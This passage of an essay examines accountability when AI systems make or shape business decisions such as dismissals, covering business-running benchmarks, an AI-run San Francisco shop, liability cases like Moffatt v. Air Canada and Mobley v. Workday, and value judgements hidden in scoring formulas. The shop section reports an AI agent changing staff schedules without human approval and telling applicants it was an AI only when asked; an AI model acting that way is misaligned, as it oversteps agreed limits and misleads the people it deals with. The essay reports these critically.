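Fagan also considers what would happen if the record of who owns the newsletter disappeared. The software could go on sending emails and taking payments with no manager and no identifiable owner. He worries mostly about tax, and proposes reviving old rules of property law. The software would belong to its creator if someone could trace it to them, and otherwise generally to whoever first took control of it. If nobody wanted it, a government or charity would offer a bounty. These rules would provide an owner to deal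 with in future, but not someone who could justify what the software did while it had no owner.

### AI systems that have run a business

Several groups have put AI in charge of a company, or a simulation of one. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests how well AI models run NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. A model starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with business clients by writing code that uses 34 tools and a company database. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from evidence such as cancellations and complaints. Competitors improve and tastes change during the simulation. The score is the cash left at the end, and the simulation stops if the company goes bankrupt.

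The researchers tested 16 models and ran each three times. The table shows some of the results, along with those of a simple program that used fixed rules and no language model.

| Who ran the company | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
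| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | none (bankrupt by day 59) | 3 |

Only the top three models ever finished with more than they started with. Nine others survived at least once but lost money, and four went bankrupt every time. The rule-based program, which kept prices fixed and concentrated on a few groups of customers, beat them all. The comparison slightly favours the program, because Chen and colleagues searched through many versions of it and reported the best one.

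These results don't show that AI is worse than human executives, because no people took the test. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), which presents an unrelated benchmark also called CEO-Bench, didn't test people either. It suggests testing business students or working executives on the same scenarios, and says its benchmark is not intended to replace human judgement in running real companies.

The scores also change quickly. The Decoder reported earlier results in which Claude Fable 5 finished with $47.15 million, almost four times its later figure, and the table leaves out newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2. Even a much higher score would be little evidence of how well a model makes value-laden decisions, because the simulation counts only cash. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 and still came second among the models. Customers who depended on NovaMind's software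 would probably object to that outcome, even if Friedman might not have.

#### The shop that dismissed a worker

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, comes closer to the decisions at issue because its AI manager has real staff. In 2026 Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed job applicants by phone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, reports that Luna ordered tinned seafood and changed employees' schedules without human approval.

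In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, the first time to its knowledge that an AI boss had fired a person. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's staff handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and said repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, and Luna kept forgiving the worker, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, adds that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

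Luna recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the rules and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), staff at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is the worker's legal employer and guarantees the shop staff's pay. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had preferred that a person break the news. So Luna helped weigh the decision, but people raised the question, checked the answer and acted on it.

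The Next Web also reports that Luna lost the staff rota the day after opening, tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, and sometimes told job applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. By mid-August the shop had made no profit. One of its workers described Luna to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity" and called the job the easiest he had ever had.

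The dismissal is some evidence against the view that AI is more consistent than people. Luna had written down clear criteria and then failed to apply them for months, and Petersson said that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner. The case gives more support to the claim that AI decisions are easier to audit than managers' decisions. Andon Labs could see which late arrivals Luna had let pass, and it replayed the scenario with other models. The most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. Nobody can rerun a disciplinary meeting with a different manager and the same facts. However, if the replays included the company's hint about the "right fit", the models' verdicts may have reflected the company's view as much as the worker's conduct.

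The case was also easy, because most managers, whatever their values, would dismiss someone who was late for three-quarters of their shifts. If the worker had been late because of a sick child, Luna would have had to decide how much that should count, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have decided well. Newer models may do better. Reports differ on which version of Claude was running Luna in August (Opus 4.8 according to The Star, Sonnet 4.6 according to The Next Web), but a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2026, shows the name Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen.

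#### A plan to buy a company

Skyfall AI, a startup, wants to go further and buy an existing business for its AI to run. It first tested the technology on the video game *RollerCoaster Tycoon*. As of July 2026, it was offering up to $1 million for a small software or online retail company, Gizmodo reported (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). The AI would handle pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while people gradually withdrew, with the aim of doubling revenue in six months.

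Revenue growth is a poor test of whether AI can run a company well, because a business can double its revenue by selling below cost or spending heavily on advertising and end up worse off. Skyfall's own research found that current AI models did well on simple tasks but struggled when decisions had long-term consequences, and its founders say they are building a different kind of system for that reason. Customers and suppliers of the company Skyfall buys would rely on that system before anyone knew whether it worked.

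### Replacing the "measurers"

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, has already cut jobs based on a similar argument. In a *Wall Street Journal* article in May 2026, he wrote that his company had grown by 30% while laying off more than 20% of its employees, and predicted that others would soon do the same. He divides a business into builders, who create products; sellers, who sell them; and "measurers", who do everything else, including finance, legal work, compliance, internal audit and middle management. He thinks measurers are critical to a business but that AI will take their jobs, and that people should concentrate on building and selling. He says he got the idea from rereading Drucker's *The Practice of Management* (1954).

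In *AI Isn't Management. Try Explaining That to Matthew Prince*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2026) thinks Prince has misread the book. He points out that Drucker had no separate class of measurers. Measuring was one of five things that every manager does, along with setting objectives, organising, motivating and communicating, and developing people. Drucker counted foremen as managers, as well as executives. He wanted managers to use measurements to check and adjust their own work, and did not want bosses to use them to control managers. In Farrell's reading, Drucker cared less about maximising profit than about giving managers more room for judgement, which nobody can automate.

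Farrell's account of Drucker is more convincing than Prince's, which matters because Prince uses Drucker's authority to present the layoffs as sound management. But Prince could keep most of his argument without Drucker. It would then depend on whether AI can do the measurers' work. Cloudflare's growth doesn't settle that, since a company can grow for many reasons while it cuts staff.

Prince's list also includes internal auditors, lawyers and compliance officers, whose job is to question other people's decisions. They can make a manager explain herself before a tribunal hears of the case, which makes them part of the forum in Bovens's sense. At the warehouse, a compliance officer would be among the people most likely to ask why the ranking software counted medical leave as absence. If the firm had replaced that officer with AI as well, the question might not have come up until the man lost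 his job.

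## The view that AI changes little about who answers

Someone could expect AI to take over much of what managers and compliance officers do and still think that accountability will change little. One argument is that a company has to answer for its decisions, whatever tools it used to make them. Another is that managers seldom answered for hard decisions even when they made them without AI. The arguments are independent, but they are in some tension because the first relies on existing accountability and the second denies that there was ever much of it.

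### The company as decision-maker

The American philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company itself, and not only the people who work there, can be morally responsible. Every company has what he called a corporate internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own. When directors vote under those rules and in line with company policy, the company has acted, even if one of them voted only to please the chairman.

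AI fits easily into this account. If the warehouse firm's procedure is for software to rank the staff and a regional manager to approve the list, the software is part of the firm's decision structure, just as a committee would be, so the forty dismissals are the firm's decision.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose the three directors of the pharmacy chain agree to close the village branch only if its losses are permanent and the villagers can get their medicines elsewhere.

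| | Are the losses permanent? | Could villagers go elsewhere? | Close the branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition and sticks to the result, it closes the branch, although two of the three directors think it should stay open. Either of those two can truthfully tell the villagers they opposed the closure. Only the board as a body has a complete justification for it.

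List and Pettit think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the considerations on each side, and controls which option it takes. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends this reasoning about firms to machines. Economists can't explain what firms do without treating them as having beliefs and goals, and he takes this as a provisional reason to think that firms really have them. Some AI systems also have goals and representations of the world, and act on both, so they can be agents too.

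This makes List's view difficult to use in arguing that the company should answer for everything, because if the software is an agent in its own right, the company can try to blame it. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have built them to function as moral agents, or if an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his article, objects that such a transfer plausibly fills the gap only where there is already an independent case for holding the group responsible. A contract can determine who pays without making that party blameworthy.

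Not everyone accepts that groups are agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an evolutionary account in which individuals align their intentions with one another. Courts don't have to settle this dispute, because they have their own rules for when a person's act counts as the company's.

### How the law attributes acts to companies

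In civil cases, an employer generally has to pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. American criminal law has a similar rule for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly to benefit the company. English criminal law has traditionally been narrower. For offences that require a guilty mind, prosecutors had to find a person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind".

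That was often impossible in a large company. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter prosecution collapsed in 1990 because there was not enough evidence against any one senior person. An Act of 2007 now allows a jury to convict a company of manslaughter for the way its senior management organised its activities.

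A company can also have duties of its own, and Air Canada lost a small claim over a chatbot on that basis. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Another page of the website said the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

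In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

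The ruling is good evidence that blaming the software is a weak defence, but of little else. Deneys' *Company is liable for chatbot miscommunications holds Canadian tribunal* points out that the tribunal's decisions set no precedent. The case was also easy, because the chatbot had misstated a policy that the airline had already written down and had not been asked to decide whether bereaved people deserved a discount.

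#### Mobley v. Workday

A harder case is under way in California, where Derek Mobley has sued Workday, a software supplier that did not employ anybody involved. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through websites that ran on Workday's software and got none of them. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He did not sue any of the employers.

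American law forbids discrimination by an employer or its "agent". In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a software supplier could be such an agent if employers had given it a job they traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting applicants. It made no difference whether a person or a program did the job.

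Lin had tested Workday's position with an imaginary case. A supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out everybody who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without a rule about agents, it seemed nobody would be liable for the discrimination.

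Workday is hard to treat as an agent because an agent normally acts under the control of whoever appointed it, and employers can't inspect Workday's proprietary rules. Chang (2026) replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that the test is whether the employer has the right of control, even if it never uses it. An employer can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. Similarly, a lawyer is a client's agent even though the client can't dictate the lawyer's professional judgement.

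Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of disparate impact proceed. Disparate impact occurs when a practice disadvantages one group more than others, whatever anyone intended. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join together in the age claim. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 she let a claim proceed that the software treats signs such as career gaps as stand-ins for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools assess only qualifications.

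More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider ones that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that, as a vendor, it "made none of the decisions they challenge", because each employer configures the tools and its recruiters decide whom to reject. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone or acted as the employers' agent.

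#### When no employee is at fault

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), published the year before Lin's ruling, Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, describes a more general gap in corporate liability. The rules date from a time when only people could act for a company, so they usually start with an employee's wrong and attribute it to the employer. A firm would be liable if a warehouse manager deliberately picked out older workers for dismissal, but if software picked them out and nobody at the firm knew, there might be no guilty employee to start from. Diamantis warns that companies can reduce their liability by automating, and proposes that courts treat an algorithm as an employee when a company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it.

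The gap is narrower in employment than in areas where liability depends on intent, because applicants can claim disparate impact without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. But American applicants now depend heavily on private lawsuits, since an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority. Some states have instead strengthened applicants' position. In Connecticut, employers have been unable since October 2026 to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

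So the first argument is mostly right about liability. Where the law has gaps, legislators and judges can close them without stopping companies from using AI.

### A fine without an explanation

Liability is only part of accountability in Bovens's sense, because a company can pay without anyone having to give reasons. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers did not need to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. That hardly mattered to Moffatt, who had lost money and got most of it back. The man dismissed from the warehouse after cancer treatment has lost money too, but he also wants to know why the firm chose him. He can be compensated without learning the reason, and a firm that treats compensation as a running cost can use the same ranking next year.

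Defenders of the first argument can answer that companies have always sent people other than the decision-maker to tribunals. A tribunal can also decide a point against a company that gives no evidence on it. When Air Canada gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. If tribunals treated every unexplained dismissal as unfair, firms would soon make sure somebody could explain each dismissal.

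This works only for people who reach a tribunal. According to Claims Journal, there have been few lawsuits over hiring software, and experts think this could be because suing over such new technology is complicated and many applicants don't know when an employer uses it.

A deeper problem is that, under List and Pettit's own conditions, a company can be responsible only if it can understand and judge the considerations on each side, and so far companies have done this largely through their managers. Suppose the warehouse firm lets a system that counts parcels per hour decide every redundancy, and keeps nobody to ask whether anything else matters. The firm would be as liable as before but less fit to be held responsible, because nothing left in it could recognise illness or long service as a reason to keep someone.

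Some philosophers accept that responsibility can stop at the company. Garrett (1989) discusses French's view that a company's moral responsibility sometimes can't be divided among individuals, even in principle. He sees the view's appeal, since it gives outraged people a legitimate target while allowing that the managers may be innocent. Someone who has lost a job may find it less appealing, because an innocent manager may also have no explanation to give. The view also leaves open whether directors have broken their personal duties and whether any individual deserves blame for what a machine did.

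### Managers who seldom answered

The second argument is that even if nobody can explain the dismissal, this is not a new problem. Bovens took the phrase "problem of many hands" from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, whose *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) was about governments. Thompson argued that so many people contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it.

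Thompson disliked both usual solutions. Blaming whoever is at the top punishes people for things they could not have prevented, and blaming everybody together lets the worst offender hide among the rest. Like Bovens, he preferred to judge each person individually, and he did not accept ignorance as an excuse from someone who should have known. He thought many hands make responsibility hard to trace but don't remove it.

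The sociologist Robert Jackall described how companies make it harder to trace decisions to the people responsible. For *Moral Mazes* (1988), he spent several years in the early 1980s interviewing managers at large American companies, including a chemical firm and a textile firm. He found that bosses set general goals and left subordinates to work out how to reach them, which spared the bosses any knowledge that might later prove embarrassing. Bosses could then take credit for the goal if the plan succeeded and blame the subordinates' method if it failed.

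One of Jackall's cases concerns a chemical company's coking plant, where a huge bank of ovens was wearing out. Managers could have restored it for $6 million in 1975, but the chief executive had asked everybody to put off unnecessary spending, and nobody wanted to be the one who ignored him. They paid for small repairs until the ovens failed completely in 1979. The company broke a contract with a steelmaker and violated pollution rules, and the total cost was more than $100 million.

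No one had decided to let the ovens collapse. By then the managers could treat the repairs as an emergency forced on them, whereas in 1975 somebody would have had to defend a choice. Jackall also saw ambitious managers run down a plant's equipment to improve its short-term results and win promotion before the damage showed. Blame fell on whoever was in charge when things went wrong, because the companies had no system for tracing a failure back to the people who caused it.

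Jackall's vivid evidence shows how managers could escape blame, but it doesn't quite establish that they "seldom" answered for their decisions. He studied a few companies more than forty years ago, and he didn't count how often managers had to justify a decision.

#### The squirrels at Schiphol

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, uses the term "accountability sinks" for arrangements that make escaping accountability routine. They separate a decision from anyone who could be questioned about it or change it, so complaints reach no one who can answer or act on them.

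His best-known example is from Schiphol airport in Amsterdam, where 440 ground squirrels arrived in 1999, on their way from Beijing to Athens, without the right import papers. The Dutch agriculture ministry told the airline, KLM, to send them back or destroy them. KLM could not send them back, so its staff put them through an industrial shredder of the kind the poultry industry uses to kill chicks. After a public outcry, KLM apologised and said its staff had formally acted correctly but that the result was unethical.

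Nobody who heard an objection on the day would have had the authority to act on it. The staff at the shredder had instructions from KLM, and KLM had an order from the ministry. The official who issued the order was applying import rules, and the people who wrote those rules had been thinking about animal disease in general, not about these squirrels. Each could honestly say that somebody else had settled the matter. Davies explains this by arguing that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

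Firms used similar arrangements for redundancies long before they had AI. A consultant designs a points system, the personnel department fills it in, and a manager reads the result to the worker from a script. The worker asks why he lost points for being ill, and the manager says she is sorry but the scores are final. Replacing the points system with ranking software would change that conversation very little.

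### Cheaper and more common

Even if all this is true, AI could still make matters worse by making it easier to blame a system for the decision. The points system needed a consultant, a set of forms and several days of work, so a small firm would probably have let the owner choose and then face the person she had chosen. Now she can paste a staff list into a chatbot in five minutes and tell the worker that the computer ranked him last. Suppliers can also spread one arrangement to many organisations. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, although they don't all switch on the disputed features.

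The older arrangements also relied on people to carry them out. Someone at Schiphol could have refused to load the shredder or telephoned a newspaper, and a personnel officer filling in a points form may notice that a man lost his points because he had cancer. When software takes over the task, it removes one of the people who might object. It can also produce a fluent explanation for every letter, which makes it less obvious that nobody has a reason to give.

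This is still mainly a prediction. It fits the OECD's finding that unclear accountability was the problem managers most often reported with such tools, but the OECD did not ask how clear accountability had been before firms adopted the tools. A firm that logs what its software did may even be easier to investigate than Jackall's chemical company.

### Telling a new loss from an old one

To find out whether AI weakens accountability, researchers would need to measure accountability with and without it. Suppose a firm with twenty depots is about to cut jobs and introduces software that ranks workers at ten of them, chosen at random. Researchers could ask the dismissed workers at all twenty whether anyone explained why they had lost their job when a colleague had not, and whether that person could have changed the decision. They could check the answers by asking the managers to reconstruct their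 reasons without the software, and by counting how many decisions the firm reversed on appeal.

If 15 in 100 workers got a proper explanation both at depots with the software and at depots without it, the failing would predate AI. If the figure were 15 without the software and 3 with it, the loss would be new. The figure could also be higher with the software, for example because managers expected to have to defend a computer's list and prepared for it.

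A comparison of this kind would miss the effect of making selection easier. The firm might cut jobs three times as often, even if explanations were equally rare at every depot. Small employers might use software in place of a conversation between two people who knew each other. Researchers would therefore also have to count how many decisions go through such arrangements and find out what the employers who adopt them did before.

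Workday's November filing roughly compares employers that had switched on one of the disputed features with employers that had not. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that applicants in the lawsuit report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers in the first group and nearly 500 in the second. The company offers this as evidence that its AI did not cause the rejections. The comparison also suggests that employers were ignoring applicants without AI. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever employers they applied to. The comparison also does not show whether anyone at either group of employers could have explained the outcome to an applicant.

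## Whether a value-laden decision can be turned into a target

A company that ranks its staff with software can show a dismissed worker the score that put him at the bottom. The score is a good explanation only if somebody can also say why it includes those factors and gives them those weights. People who favour automation tend to think that a careful designer can make these choices in advance and leave the rest to calculation. Their opponents think that a target leaves out part of what the decision was about.

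### Facts and values

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later helped to found AI research, argued that every decision rests on both factual and value premises. Evidence could show whether a factual premise, such as a figure for the village pharmacy's losses, is true. A value premise is a claim about what to aim for, such as that the chain ought to serve the village, and evidence alone can't prove it. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, quotes Simon's remark that reason "goes to work only after it has been supplied with" premises, which must include some "should's" as well as some "is's".

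On this account, a computer can do a great deal once it has both, but somebody has to supply the values. This is true even when managers aren't trying to maximise anything. EBSCO's *Simon Publishes Administrative Behavior* explains that Simon thought administrators have limited knowledge and limited powers of calculation, so they look for a satisfactory solution rather than the best one. A manager might accept the first redundancy list that keeps output high enough and treats people fairly enough, but someone still has to decide how much output and fairness is enough.

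Simon's distinction suggests that directors could choose the values and leave the facts to software. Diamantopoulos (2007) argues that strictly separating the two is almost impossible, and that even efficiency is a feature of the whole decision, not only its factual side. When a company makes redundancies, for example, the answer to a seemingly factual question, such as how much a worker produced last year, can depend on whether it is fair to count the months she was away.

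### Three workers, three answers

Suppose the warehouse has to dismiss one of three packers. Last year A packed 90,000 parcels, B packed 60,000 and C packed 70,000, but B was on leave for four months.

If the firm ranks A, B and C by raw output, B goes. But B produced 60 in eight months, which is equivalent to 90 over a full year. If the firm adjusts for months worked, A and B both score 90 and C goes.

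Now suppose the firm also wants to consider how badly dismissal would hurt each of them. It rates the hardship at 20 for A, 30 for B and 80 for C, who supports a disabled parent and would struggle to find other work. Each worker's score is the adjusted output plus the hardship multiplied by a weight, *w*, and the worker with the lowest score goes:

- A scores 90 + 20*w*
- B scores 90 + 30*w*
- C scores 70 + 80*w*

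B scores higher than A if hardship counts at all, so the choice is between A and C. Their scores are equal when 90 + 20*w* = 70 + 80*w*, which gives *w* = 1/3. C goes if the weight is lower than that, and A goes if it is higher.

| What the firm scores | A | B | C | Who goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 90 | 60 | 70 | B |
| Output adjusted for months worked | 90 | 90 | 70 | C |
| Adjusted output plus hardship, *w* = 0.2 | 94 | 96 | 86 | C |
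| Adjusted output plus hardship, *w* = 0.5 | 100 | 105 | 110 | A |

Each of these objectives is defensible. Raw output measures what the firm got from each packer, adjusted output better indicates how fast they work, and the last objective accounts for how dismissal affects people. (The law may rule out using raw output, depending on the kind of leave, and the treatment of leave is also at issue in the lawsuit over layoffs at Meta.) Every row uses the same facts and correct arithmetic, but each worker loses the job under one objective or another. More accurate data would not tell the firm which objective to use.

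The weight of 1/3 means that one point of hardship counts as much as a third of a unit of output. This weight depends on the scale the firm chose. If the firm had rated hardship from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, the same threshold would be 3.33. If a company tells its staff that it gives hardship "a weight of one", they therefore cannot tell how much hardship counts until the company also explains how it measures it.

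The adjustment for leave can affect the result more than the weight does, even though it looks like a technical matter. If the firm adds hardship to raw output, B scores 60 + 30*w*, which is always below C's score and is below A's unless *w* is above 3. B therefore loses the job at any weight below 3, which is nine times the threshold that separates A from C. An analyst who leaves the output column unadjusted could cause B to lose the job before any director has thought about hardship.

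So optimisation has only moved the value judgement in this decision to whoever chose the measure of output, the scale for hardship and the weight. An executive who followed Friedman would still be choosing a weight, probably zero.

This could be good for accountability. Suppose that before anyone runs the ranking, the personnel director writes down, with her reasons, that output will be adjusted for leave and hardship will have a weight of 0.2. When C loses the job, C can ask a tribunal or a union to find out why the weight wasn't 0.5, and a particular person has to reply.

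If the director already knows the scores when she sets the weight, she can get rid of C by choosing 0.3 or A by choosing 0.4, and then present a personal decision as a policy. Fixing the weight in advance prevents this, but then she can't consider anything about the three packers that she didn't foresee. She can explain why the firm has its rule, but she may have no good answer when C asks why the firm applied it in C's case.

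### What a target does to next year's figures

The example takes the packers' output as given, but they may work differently once they know how the firm chose. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker and can measure only some of them.

In their main model, the burden of effort on a worker depends on the total attention the worker gives to all tasks. Extra pay for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. Their leading example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the tests. Paying factory workers by the piece may also lead them to produce more goods of lower quality, or to wear out the machines.

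The warehouse has the same problem. Suppose A spends 36 hours a week packing and four hours teaching new staff. If jobs depend on the number of parcels packed, A has a good reason to pack for all 40 hours. The ranking software would register the 11% rise in A's output as an improvement, even though the new staff would get no help.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in these conditions the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, even if the measure is good. More generally, the harder it is to measure a worker's other tasks, the weaker the incentive for the measured task should be. This depends on the model's assumption that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The model fits some evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite from the electronics industry, where firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than independent agents when sales performance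 was hard to measure.

Their result suggests that a target gets less reliable once people's jobs depend on it, and the threat of dismissal is a very strong incentive. But the result is about how people divide their attention, so it doesn't show that software is worse than a manager at ranking this year's figures. A manager who dismissed people by parcel count would cause the same distortion. Adding hardship to the formula doesn't solve this, because workers would then have a reason to exaggerate their troubles, and those who keep theirs private would lose out.

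Two remedies follow from the same paper. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, or it can replace incentives with rules. The warehouse could give new staff a full-time trainer, whom it would have to judge by something other than parcels packed. Or it could require every packer to spend four hours a week teaching.

### Hard choices

In their IMD article, Hoque and his partners move too quickly from the lack of a common scale to the conclusion that algorithms can't decide. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang points out that things with no common unit can still be easy to rank. Nobody can say how many slices of apple pie are worth a lifetime achievement, but the achievement is clearly better. Likewise, the pharmacy chain doesn't need an exchange rate between money and public service to know that it shouldn't abandon a village to save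 £10 a year.

Chang thinks the real difficulty lies in choices where one option is better in some ways, the other is better in other ways, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. She argues that such options need not be equally good. For example, you might taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and find that neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream then definitely improves the pie. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally good, the improved pie would be better than the sorbet. But you may reasonably find that it still isn't. So the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally good, although neither was better.

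She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Two options are on a par when they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall, like a career in law and a career in philosophy.

The same test works on packers A and C. Suppose a manager has read both files and thinks that neither dismissal would be better. She then learns that A's output was 91, not 90. If she still thinks that neither would be better, she did not regard the two dismissals as equally good. A formula can't reproduce this attitude. With a weight of exactly 1/3, A and C have the same score, so one more unit of output for A means that C is dismissed.

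Some philosophers would say that one dismissal is better and the manager just doesn't know which. Chang's reply is most convincing for desserts, because people are authorities on what tastes good to them. No manager has that kind of authority on whose dismissal is worse. Chang argues that people can be certain enough for practical purposes in other cases too, but a manager who felt certain about A and C might only be tired of thinking about them.

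#### Settling them by commitment

When two options are on a par and the reasons for them have, in a sense, run out, Chang thinks a person can commit to one rather than toss a coin, and so create a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to the security of a legal career gives herself a new reason to become a lawyer. She could also rationally drift into law because it was the easiest path, but then she would not have committed herself to it. Chang told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that machines can't exercise this power for us (*Ruth Chang*, 2026).

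This is a promising account of how a company decides what its purpose is or what it refuses to do. The pharmacy chain's directors might find that closing the branch and keeping it open are on a par, and then commit to being a chain that serves villages. If they let software choose, they would be drifting instead of making that commitment themselves.

Chang's account of commitment is less satisfactory for redundancies. Chang's examples are mostly about people's own lives, but when a manager commits to productivity, C bears the consequences. C could fairly reply that the manager's commitment gives C no reason to accept the result. A commitment in Chang's sense also needs no recognition from anyone else, and a person can abandon it a moment later. A tribunal would want something firmer, such as a policy the company had published and was bound to follow.

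#### Chang's proposal for AI

Chang thinks machines can't commit for us, but she does not want to ban them from deciding. In *Human in the Loop!*, she calls the attempt to restrict technology to giving advice "unfortunate", because nobody could enforce the restriction and banks' algorithms have for years determined who gets a mortgage. She thinks most current AI is built on the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, and so forces a ranking where there isn't one. She would rather redesign these systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people.

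*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project in which engineers and philosophers are trying to build AI systems that refer a decision to people when the options are on a par. In recruitment, the software would rank most candidates by set criteria. If two good candidates were on a par, it would alert the hiring committee, which would decide what mattered most in that case. The committee's decision would also shape how the algorithm worked in future. So far this is a one-year project with simplified "toy" models.

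The proposal would have people do the weighing when calculation can't settle a decision, which is when a rejected candidate is most likely to want an explanation. But if the committee's answer then becomes part of the algorithm, the next candidate in a similar position may again face a rule made by people who were thinking about somebody else.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that systems built to optimise can't recognise hard choices, but complains that Chang doesn't say which kinds of AI she means or discuss advanced language models. Wang explains the problem using the two usual ways of optimising for several objectives. One is to combine them into a single score, as in the table above. The other is to discard any option that is worse than some alternative in at least one respect and better in none. Using adjusted output, the second method rules out dismissing B, because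 this would lose as much output as dismissing A and cause more hardship. Dismissing A and dismissing C both remain options.

The method doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. It would keep both options in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since the cake is better in one respect. Its result also depends on how the firm treats leave. If the firm uses raw output, dismissing B would lose less output and cause less hardship than dismissing C, so the method would rule out dismissing C, and the remaining options would be to dismiss A or B.

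As an alternative, Wang suggests running several scoring models with slightly different but reasonable weights, and treating the choice as hard if their results differ. Suppose the warehouse uses weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. B stays under all three models. The first two select C for dismissal and the third selects A, so the system refers the choice between A and C to a person. If A's output rises to 91, the threshold moves from 0.33 to 0.35 and the results still differ, much as they should on Chang's argument.

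This is better than a single score, which would imply a precision that nobody has. But somebody must still decide which weights are reasonable. If the firm considered only weights between 0.1 and 0.3, the models would all dismiss C and the system would report no difficulty.

### Language models have no fixed score

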